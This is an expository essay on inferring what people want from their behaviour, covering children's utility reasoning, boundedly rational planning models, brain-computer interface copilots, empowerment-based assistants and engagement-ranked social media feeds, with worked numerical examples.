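Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, propose that people tell such cases apart using a "naive utility calculus". ("Naive" here just means untaught.) The idea is that people expect one another to maximize

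U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a)

where R(s) is how rewarding the person finds the state s, and C(a) is how costly they find the action a that leads to it. Both can differ between people. If Sally jumps over a wall to get a cookie, an observer learns only that the cookie was worth the jump. She may love cookies, or she may find jumping easy.

Refusals are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose Ruth and Omar are both invited to walk up a hill to see the view. Ruth values the view at 2 and the climb at −3. Omar values the view at 8, but he has a bad knee, so he values the climb at −9. The walk is worth −1 to each of them, so both refuse.

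| Offer | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Walk up | 2 − 3 = −1 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Walk up, with a breakfast worth 5 at the top | 7 − 3 = 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 |
| Take a cable car that costs each of them 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

The breakfast doesn't help an observer, because it makes the walk more attractive to both of them by the same amount. A threat wouldn't help either, and Caplan's Gun-to-the-Head Test for smokers has the same problem. The cable car does help, because it replaces their different costs with the same one, and only Omar gets on. But if the ride cost only 1, Ruth would take it too.

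Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether five- and six-year-olds reason like this. An experimenter told them that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of the puppets could climb a tall box. With both treats on a short box, each puppet took the cookie. When the experimenter moved the cookie to the tall box, each took the cracker.

The puppets had behaved identically, and neither had tried to climb the tall box. Still, 12 of 16 children correctly said that Cookie Monster was the one who couldn't climb. He had a reason to climb for the cookie, whereas Grover lost nothing by taking the cracker. When Grover was instead the puppet with a favorite treat, 13 of 16 chose him.

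The children could also infer preferences from how hard each treat was to reach. A third puppet, Ernie, took a banana when a banana and a watermelon slice were both on the short box, but took the watermelon when the banana was on the tall one. Although he had taken each fruit once, 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana best. When children had to find out for themselves whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favorite treat on the tall box. This was the more informative choice, because a puppet would take its favorite from the short box whether or not it could climb.

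In the climbing experiments, the experimenter told the children what the puppets liked. But someone who sees a stranger turn down a walk has to work out both what the stranger would gain from it and how much effort it would take, and a single refusal isn't enough to determine both.

### A program that expects short-sighted plans

If a person ruins their own chances of reaching a goal, an inverse planning program that allows only for random errors may infer that they wanted something else. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that models people as planning only a few steps ahead.

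One test is a maze with three colored gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. A player who wants a gem behind two doors may use a key on the nearer door before collecting the other keys, and then get stuck.

The program models the player as someone who explores a limited number of possible positions, walks to a promising one and then plans again. The chance of exploring a position s next is

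P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s)] / γ)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the gem, and γ sets how random the search is. If the rough estimate ignores doors, the player can walk into a dead end while trying to reach the gem.

To infer the goal, the program uses a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search:

1. It creates a set of imaginary players, for example ten who want each gem, with no plans yet.
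2. Each time the real player moves, every imaginary player takes the next step of its own plan. If its plan has run out or no longer fits the situation, the program searches a little further and extends it.
3. The program gives more weight to imaginary players whose positions match the real player's.
4. If a few imaginary players hold most of the weight, the program drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It can also give some of them a new goal, or a new plan from the point where they went wrong.
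5. It adds up the weights for each gem to get the probability that the real player wants it.

Suppose the real player spends a key on the first door to the blue gem and gets stuck. Suppose also that six of the ten imaginary players who want the blue gem do the same, along with one who wants the yellow gem and none who want the red. The program then gives the blue gem a probability of 6/7, or 86%. If the imaginary players planned perfectly, none who wanted the blue gem would waste the key, so the program would rule out the correct answer.

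Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program with the standard method, inverse reinforcement learning that assumes Boltzmann rationality. They asked eight people to infer the players' goals from ten routes through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed. The program's answers correlated with the people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method.

They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of a route. They tried two versions of the standard method, one with advance access to the players' routes.

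| Task | Possible goals | New program | Standard method | Standard method with advance look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems behind doors | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

With gems and servers, the standard method did no better than guessing, largely because it had to work out good moves for a huge number of positions and never finished. With an advance look, it did better than the new program by this stage of the route. The table therefore supports the claim that short-sighted planning saves computation more strongly than the claim that it explains mistakes better. The new program did better earlier on, ranking the right gem first 74% of the time after a quarter of a route through the maze, compared with 44% for the standard method with an advance look.

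The inefficient routes in this test also came from the same kind of short-sighted planner that the program assumes. On routes taken by five real people, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task, again after three quarters of the route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to understand how people fail to reach their goals, and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired."

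### Spelling "pear" as "paer"

People also make mistakes unrelated to planning. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the program to allow for accidental moves and for people who briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. The extension does not cover people who misjudge how a device responds to them.

In one video, someone stacking lettered blocks wants to spell "pear" but builds "paer" and later corrects it. The 27 people in the analysis recognized the goal as soon as all four letters were in the stack, and so did the extended program. The standard method gave a higher probability to words like "reap", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does.

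In the maze, 18 people identified the gem a player wanted as soon as the player wasted a key on the first door, even though that gem was now out of reach. The standard method treated what the player could still get as what the player wanted, so its guess wrongly shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one still available without a key.

Overall, the extended program's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task. Simpler programs did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. In the maze, programs that allowed only for accidental moves fitted people's answers better when the mistakes were accidental moves. In the spelling task, the standard method worked well for short-sighted plans, probably because the player could undo them in a move or two. The extended program's extra detail seems to matter most when a mistake is large or irreversible.

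People could infer goals without being able to say what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants to describe the mistakes in the spelling task, the participants correctly identified accidental moves only 20% of the time.

### Language models

AI language models are trained on many descriptions of people trying to do things, so they might not need a hand-built model of mistakes. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning. The resulting program inferred what people were looking for in 300 scenarios set in an apartment. It was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods tested, including GPT-4 on its own, which is now long out of date.

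*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models without giving them worked examples. The models received part of a sequence of actions and had to choose among possible goals. With only a few actions, they tended to fail to rule out enough goals, and some still had this problem when given more evidence.

A model could do well on unfinished plans by picking the goal the actions lead toward, yet still infer the wrong goal when a plan has failed, as with the player who wasted a key. To test this, researchers could give a language model the moves from the maze and the spelling task, including the irreversible mistakes. They would need to list only the moves, because a description like "tried to pull the dumbbell apart" states the goal, which Meltzoff's 18-month-olds had to infer from seeing a hand slip.

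### When there is no attempt to see

The adult in Meltzoff's experiment made the attempts easy to recognize by trying three times and missing the same target in different ways. Most people who fall short of a goal give less clear evidence. Someone who says they want to lose weight may show an observer no attempt, either because they plan to start on Monday or because their attempts are hard to see. For example, turning down a second helping because of a diet looks the same as turning it down because of being full.

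Meltzoff uses a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A person forms a *prior intention* in advance and may never act on it, while an *intention in action* is part of making a purposeful movement. Meltzoff thought that 18-month-olds might grasp intentions in action but doubted that they consider prior intentions. Adults do consider them, but with no movement to observe, they usually have to rely on what the person says.

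Another problem with the gem program is that all its imaginary players want a gem. If the real player stands still and none of the imaginary players explains this better than the others, the program's probabilities don't change. Adding imaginary players who want nothing would make the program worse at judging someone who wants the blue gem but can't walk, because it would infer from their stillness that they didn't want a gem. A better test would be to put the blue gem within reach and see whether they pick it up.

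## Misjudged controls: helping a person whose actions miss their aim

Putting the blue gem within reach can show whether a person wants it, but only if they know how to pick it up. A player who thinks the left arrow key moves them right will walk away from a gem they want. Aristotle's man with the catapult made the same kind of error, as does a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake. Such people know what they want and can act, but they are wrong about what their action will do.

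### A thermostat mistaken for a tap

Suppose a woman comes home every evening to a cold room and turns the thermostat to 30°C. She wants the room at 20°C, but she thinks the dial works like a tap, letting heat in faster the further she turns it. The dial only sets the temperature at which the heating switches off, so the room warms at the same speed on either setting. She turns the dial down when she feels warm enough, so she gets the room she wants and never discovers her mistake.

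The table gives invented values for how good each setting looks to her, depending on what she wants and what she believes. The last column converts these values into probabilities using the Boltzmann rule (α = 1), which assumes that people usually choose the option that looks better to them.

| What she wants | What she thinks the dial sets | Value of 20 | Value of 30 | Chance of choosing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
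| A room at 20°C | Final temperature | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| A room at 30°C | Final temperature | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| A room at 20°C | Speed of heating | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| A room at 30°C | Speed of heating | 2 | 4 | 88% |

Suppose a program starts with a 90% probability that she wants 20°C and assumes that she understands the dial. After five evenings, it gives a 98% probability that she wants 30°C, and if it controls the heating, it will make her uncomfortably hot. A program that accounts for what she believes about the dial stays at 90%, because she would turn the dial to 30 whichever temperature she wanted. It would learn more from when she turns the dial down.

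### Adding beliefs to the choice rule

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method for such cases. They call a person's idea of how the world responds to each action an *internal dynamics model*. It enters the choice rule beside the reward:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

Q(s, a) is how good action a looks to the person in situation s. T(s′ | s, a) is the internal dynamics model, the probability the person assigns to ending up in situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The sum is over all possible next situations. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the real dynamics for T, so it assumes that people understand how their actions affect what happens next.

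If T and R are both unknown, many combinations of the two will explain the same behavior. Reddy and colleagues therefore start with tasks for which they give the program the goals. With R fixed, the program adjusts T to make the person's actions as probable as possible. It then uses that T to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

The program needs more than one task whose goal it knows. If it knows only that the woman wanted 20°C, it can explain her behavior by supposing she thinks every setting leads to 20°C. That explanation fails if she also turns the dial to 30 when someone asks her for 18°C or 22°C. The program can also assume that people expect only results that some available action could really produce. In tests, this assumption helped when a simulated person had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but it didn't help reliably when the mix-up varied from place to place.

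In another test, simulated users who mixed up their buttons tried to reach targets on a grid of 49 squares. The standard method could not infer their targets until the program had first learned their internal dynamics model, which is what they believed each button did. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

### Landing by the wrong physics

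Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players found it very hard and often crashed, flying as though they underestimated gravity. The internal dynamics model that best explained their flights was a slower version of the game.

Whenever a player pressed a key, the program used this model to work out where the player expected the lander to go next, then fired whichever thrusters would bring it closest to that position under the real physics. The program needed no information about where the player wanted to land. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in varying order. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less.

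On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, players without help gave "My actions were carried out" an average of 4.8, but "My intended actions were carried out" only 2.8. The lander more or less responded to what they pressed without doing what they meant. Help raised the second score to 5.3, while the first did not change significantly.

It is less certain that the players had false beliefs about the physics. A player who understands the game but reacts late might also fly as if the game ran more slowly. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real physics but find it too demanding to plan with. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is probably easier for anyone to fly. To separate these explanations, researchers could give players unlimited time to predict where the lander will drift after a given key press, since players with a false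 belief would still get it wrong.

The study also tested only half the method on people. Reddy and colleagues inferred unknown rewards only for simulated users, whose beliefs and goals the researchers had chosen.

### Copilots for people with paralysis

When someone steers a cursor with brain signals, the problem is usually a noisy connection rather than a false belief. The paralyzed man who used an electrode sleeve to squeeze a ball had surgically implanted electrodes and years of practice. Scalp electrodes don't require surgery, but they pick up a much weaker signal.

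*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), by Johannes Lee and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that combines scalp recordings with AI copilots that help complete the movement. One copilot helps move a cursor to targets, and another helps move blocks with a robotic arm. For a participant with paralysis, the cursor copilot raised the rate of hitting targets 3.9-fold. With the robotic-arm copilot, the participant could move blocks to specific places, which had been impossible without AI. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a version of this task with four blocks. Both results are for one person, so they don't show how much a typical patient would benefit.

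Copilots can guess a target because many everyday actions have a goal and follow predictable patterns, as Springer Nature's release *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* points out. A reaching arm usually ends at an object, so the program has to choose among a few objects rather than all possible movements. Weak evidence then adds up quickly. Suppose there are two equally likely targets and each reading of the brain signal points to the right one 60% of the time. If eight of ten independent readings point left, the odds in favor of the left target are 1.5⁶ to 1, which is a probability of about 92%.

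A wrong guess can be worse than no help. Suppose a copilot mixes the person's command with its own guess, giving the guess a weight of 0.7. If the person steers left at full speed and the copilot steers right at full speed, the cursor moves right at 40% of full speed, even if the program read the brain signal perfectly. The person can object only through the same noisy signal that made the copilot necessary. Someone watching the screen would see the cursor move smoothly to the wrong target and might think the person chose it.

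People may also care how much of the work they do themselves. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which giving robots more autonomy reduced users' workload without making the results less accurate. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which users preferred more control, even though highly autonomous systems could outperform them. Such users have a preference about their own volitions, in that they want the block moved and want to move it themselves.

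### Helping without guessing

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should not guess at all, but make it easier for the person to reach whatever they might want. They measured this with *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S is the situation it leads to, and I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much the actions determine the situation. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach.

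In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls four doors around a person. One is too small to use, and two lead to the same place. If the robot opens the fourth door and one of the two that lead to the same place, the person can get to three places, counting the room they are in. That gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Opening the other two doors doesn't increase this number.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulation where heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach.

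| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Guesses between two squares, one of them the goal | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two squares, neither of them the goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed where it was. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took almost twice as many steps as an assistant that could guess well.

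They also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot approximated it by the spread of places the lander could reach through random maneuvers. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the empowerment term. The copilot with the term had learned to keep the lander steady, which made it easier to steer. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and hovered instead, because the lander could reach more places from the air than after landing.

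### From kitchens to code

Standard empowerment counts everything a person could do, including things they never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actual choices affect what happens later. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 points with an assistant that used this measure, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred the cook's rewards.

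In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the cook's choice more influence, but a cook who wanted soup quickly might have preferred help with the second pot. Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward over a long enough period. The proof assumes that every situation is equally likely to be the person's goal, so a half-empty pot is as likely as a finished soup.

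*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the model predicted incorrectly. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result when they write predictable code, so the assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

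The training examples came from existing programs, in which a language model estimated the probability of each successive piece of code. Each example ends before the product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. For pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.41 and 0.04. With a threshold of 1/16 (about 0.06), the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

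Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could add at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. They did not know which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the trained one (9.6 per suggestion, compared with 12.9).

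The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long and came less often, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. In simulations, however, it did better than models trained to make short suggestions. Ellis and colleagues used only competition-style programming problems, in which the programmer's goal is clear.

### Useless switches and mislabeled buttons

A person may have many options but want none of them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine an assistant choosing between two control panels for a person with four possible goals. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 different sequences, or 9 bits. The second panel lets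 the person reach any of the four goals but allows only 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the first panel because it has more bits.

Empowerment also doesn't account for mistaken beliefs about the controls. A person whose four buttons lead to four different rooms has two bits of empowerment, even if they mix up all the buttons and end up in the wrong room every time. If we used empowerment to measure how well the woman can control her heating, we would overlook her false theory of the thermostat.

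Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids both problems. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the probability that they would reach it if they tried, given a model of how they behave, including their mistakes. It then applies an exponent greater than 1 to each probability (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2) and adds up the results. The sum is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably attain, and its logarithm is the person's power.

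This measure can favor shorter menus. Suppose a diner values the dish they want at 2 and every other dish at 0, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. With two dishes they get the right one 88% of the time, and the sum is 2 × 0.88² = 1.55. With six dishes the sum rises to 2.13, but with twenty it falls to 1.57 because they so often choose the wrong dish.

Neither measure specifies whose options should count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant serving one person reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 96% of computer-generated environments, depending partly on the assistant's objective and abilities.

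### Cigarettes out of reach

Some people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on vacation. An assistant that protected their options would discourage them from having the child. A smoker who wants to quit may want someone to hide the cigarettes, even though this removes an option and doesn't let them do anything they couldn't already do in principle.

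Suppose the smoker may want either to smoke this evening or to get through it without smoking. With cigarettes in the kitchen, a smoker trying to abstain would succeed only 30% of the time. The assistant can leave the cigarettes there, hide them, or provide a box with a timer that the smoker can choose to lock in the morning.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Chance of smoking, if that is the goal | Chance of abstaining, if that is the goal | Heitzig and Potham's sum |
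|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes in the kitchen | 1 bit | 100% | 30% | 1.09 |
| Assistant hides them | 0 bits | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Box the smoker can lock | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

Hiding the cigarettes lowers the smoker's empowerment, and the box doesn't raise it, because empowerment doesn't account for how hard the smoker finds it to abstain. Heitzig and Potham's measure is also slightly higher when the cigarettes stay in the kitchen than when they are hidden, because it gives smoking and abstaining equal weight as goals. But it is much higher with the box. So the objection defeats an assistant that only counts options, but not one that also counts a reliable way to give options up.

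The box works only if it stays locked. If the smoker asks the assistant to open it that evening, opening it would raise the sum from 1.00 to 1.09, so an assistant that recalculated then would open it. Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would make binding commitments because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. But their proof assumes a perfectly rational person, who would not need the box.

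They also expect the assistant to withhold the means of self-harm from people who would probably use them, because serious harm limits what people can do later. An assistant might hide cigarettes for this reason, but it would also hide them from Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad to have the craving and wants to smoke.

To treat the two addicts differently, the assistant needs to estimate what each of them wants. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it. Hiding the cigarettes then scores higher than leaving them in the kitchen once the assistant is more than about 52% sure that the smoker wants to abstain. The box still scores highest unless the assistant is completely certain. The smoker's decision to lock it would also be better evidence of what they want than most of what the assistant could observe that evening.

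## Feeds ranked by clicks: when behavior and stated wishes disagree

An assistant helping one smoker can ask before it hides the cigarettes, but a social media company has to choose posts for millions of people at once, and it relies mostly on records of what they tap, watch and reply to. Engineers call the software that makes these choices a recommender system.

### How a feed ranks posts

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, describes the usual steps in building a feed. Software removes illegal material, picks candidate posts for each user, and then ranks them.

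The ranking starts with predictions of what the user will do with each post. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Real systems often add hundreds more terms, but the weights alone can determine what a person sees. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. They have a 2% chance of liking a post that insults the party they vote for and a 5% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to the insult's 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the insult ranks higher, with 1.37 to the photo's 0.37.

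A ranking like this assumes that people want to see whatever they react to, which is revealed preference applied to each tap. Companies make this assumption because they can record every tap but can't observe whether anyone enjoyed what they saw. They also earn money from advertisements, so they want people to stay, and this kind of ranking keeps people on the platform longer. In 2020, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

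### Two selves sharing one thumb

Many people say they regret the time they spend on these platforms. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that cared only about its users' happiness, and not about advertising revenue, would fail them if it measured their happiness by how much they used the platform. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away.

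In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the scrolling. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self and costs it W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and then the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the feed. The averages are:

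Items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted to see, and the second covers the ones they scrolled through afterward. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
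|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Any harder than that | 4/5 | over 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

If sessions grow from five items to nine, the company can't tell from their length whether it has nearly doubled the benefit to the user or removed most of it. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions will get longer until the user gets nothing out of them and quits.

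The main result applies to any range of feeds a company might choose from. If the feed people use most is not the one that benefits them most, then either it is more moreish than that one, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second case can occur without an impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching when one short video would have told them what they needed.

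A gym member who skips a session compares exercise with the sofa and prefers the sofa. In this model, someone who keeps scrolling after having had enough doesn't compare any options until the impulsive self gives up control, so the extra items they view are very poor evidence of a preference.

The sudden quitting depends on assuming that the reflective self is sophisticated and knows how long it will get stuck. A naive person would expect to leave after five items and might keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also choose to count only the reflective self's benefit, and someone who thinks an idle hour of scrolling is a good hour will not accept that measure.

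### The Twitter audit

The model shows only that use and satisfaction can diverge. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

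The comparison with followed accounts matters because people who see angry tweets may simply follow angry people. Their choice of whom to follow can't explain any difference between the two sets.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
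| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement ranking to those in a chronological feed, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. The ranking made readers happier as well as angrier, which Milli and colleagues had not expected.

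They then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement feed, and it left readers happier. It also contained less hostility between the political sides, but nearly all of that drop came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with.

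People may well want that, in which case they will learn less about what their opponents think from a feed that gives them what they ask for. But the researchers had only 20 tweets per person, about half of which came from the engagement ranking. Civil tweets from the other side may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to choose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. These differed from an engagement-maximizing feed even more than randomly ordered feeds did, yet they exposed people to opposing views about as much.

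### A like is not a reply

So far "behavior" has covered everything from following an account to pausing over a photograph. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) distinguished some of these behaviors in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They measured how well each person's ranking of values matched what appeared in the feed, on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

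The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). The posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts conflicted slightly with people's values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts also agreed with people's stated values, but replies disagreed slightly with them among Democrats (−0.07) and barely agreed with them among Republicans (0.06). This makes sense if people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as in the example of the holiday photo and the insult.

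The reactions came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies caused the mismatch. If they did, the error lies in how the software interprets behavior. Someone who writes an angry reply may want to defend their party but not to see more posts that make them angry. Like the man in Aristotle's example who set off a catapult because he misunderstood it, they may not know that the software counts a reply as a request for similar posts.

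### What behavior gets right

None of this shows that companies should go by what people say. People can say in a survey that they want more science and less gossip without giving anything up, and the answer makes them look good. Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether the question was if a post makes *you* angry or if it would make *people* angry. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it.

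Stated wishes also leave out trade-offs. Like "I want to be thin", "I want less politics" has an unspoken "other things being equal". A feed has limited space, so a company needs to know what the user would accept instead and whether they would still open the app. In the Twitter audit, people could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so a tweet they loved and one they would barely tolerate could both score 1. The researchers broke such ties at random.

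Choices between competing posts do contain some of this information, and they far outnumber survey answers. To use surveys at scale, a company has to predict how the users it didn't survey would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

The best way to defend using behavior as evidence of what people want may be to measure it over a longer time. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite, removing some of its quality filters for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self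 decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be better evidence of what people value than session length. They are still imperfect, since a naive user also returns.

### Letting people choose

Companies could also let users control how their feeds are ranked, but most users ignore these controls. On most of the platforms represented at the workshop, only a few percent of people used any ranking control apart from following accounts.

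People who leave a setting unchanged are not necessarily content with it. An internal Meta document from 2021 reports that only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn this option on, while 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure measures how many people want to see like counts. The gap comes from the default setting, which also mattered for gym members whose contracts renewed automatically.

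Trials of new feed controls can be misleading when they measure success by clicks. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), users could switch between a standard personalized ranking and a more varied one. They clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the standard ranking and 62.1% in the varied one, and the paper concludes that people prefer personalization by default. But someone might switch to the varied ranking because they click too readily on the usual things. A control that helped this person would look like a failure if it were judged by clicks.

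*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) asked people directly which feed they preferred. When software built a feed from an interview about what the person wanted, 48% preferred it to a baseline feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. A more structured manual method did no better than the baseline, with 33% preferring its feed and 28% the baseline, so how people are asked evidently matters. Asking people directly has the opposite bias, because people who have just explained what they want may feel they ought to like the result.

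A third option is to measure an outcome such as well-being, rather than clicks or opinions about the feed. In a 2023 trial, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged with X (by 0.14 standard deviations), but the trial found no significant effect on their well-being. The extra use seems to have done them little good or harm on average, although seven weeks may be too short to tell.

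In the same trial, some people who had used the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Following an account may therefore not be a purely deliberate choice. The chronological feed, which researchers use as a record of people's own choices, partly reflects what the algorithm showed them.

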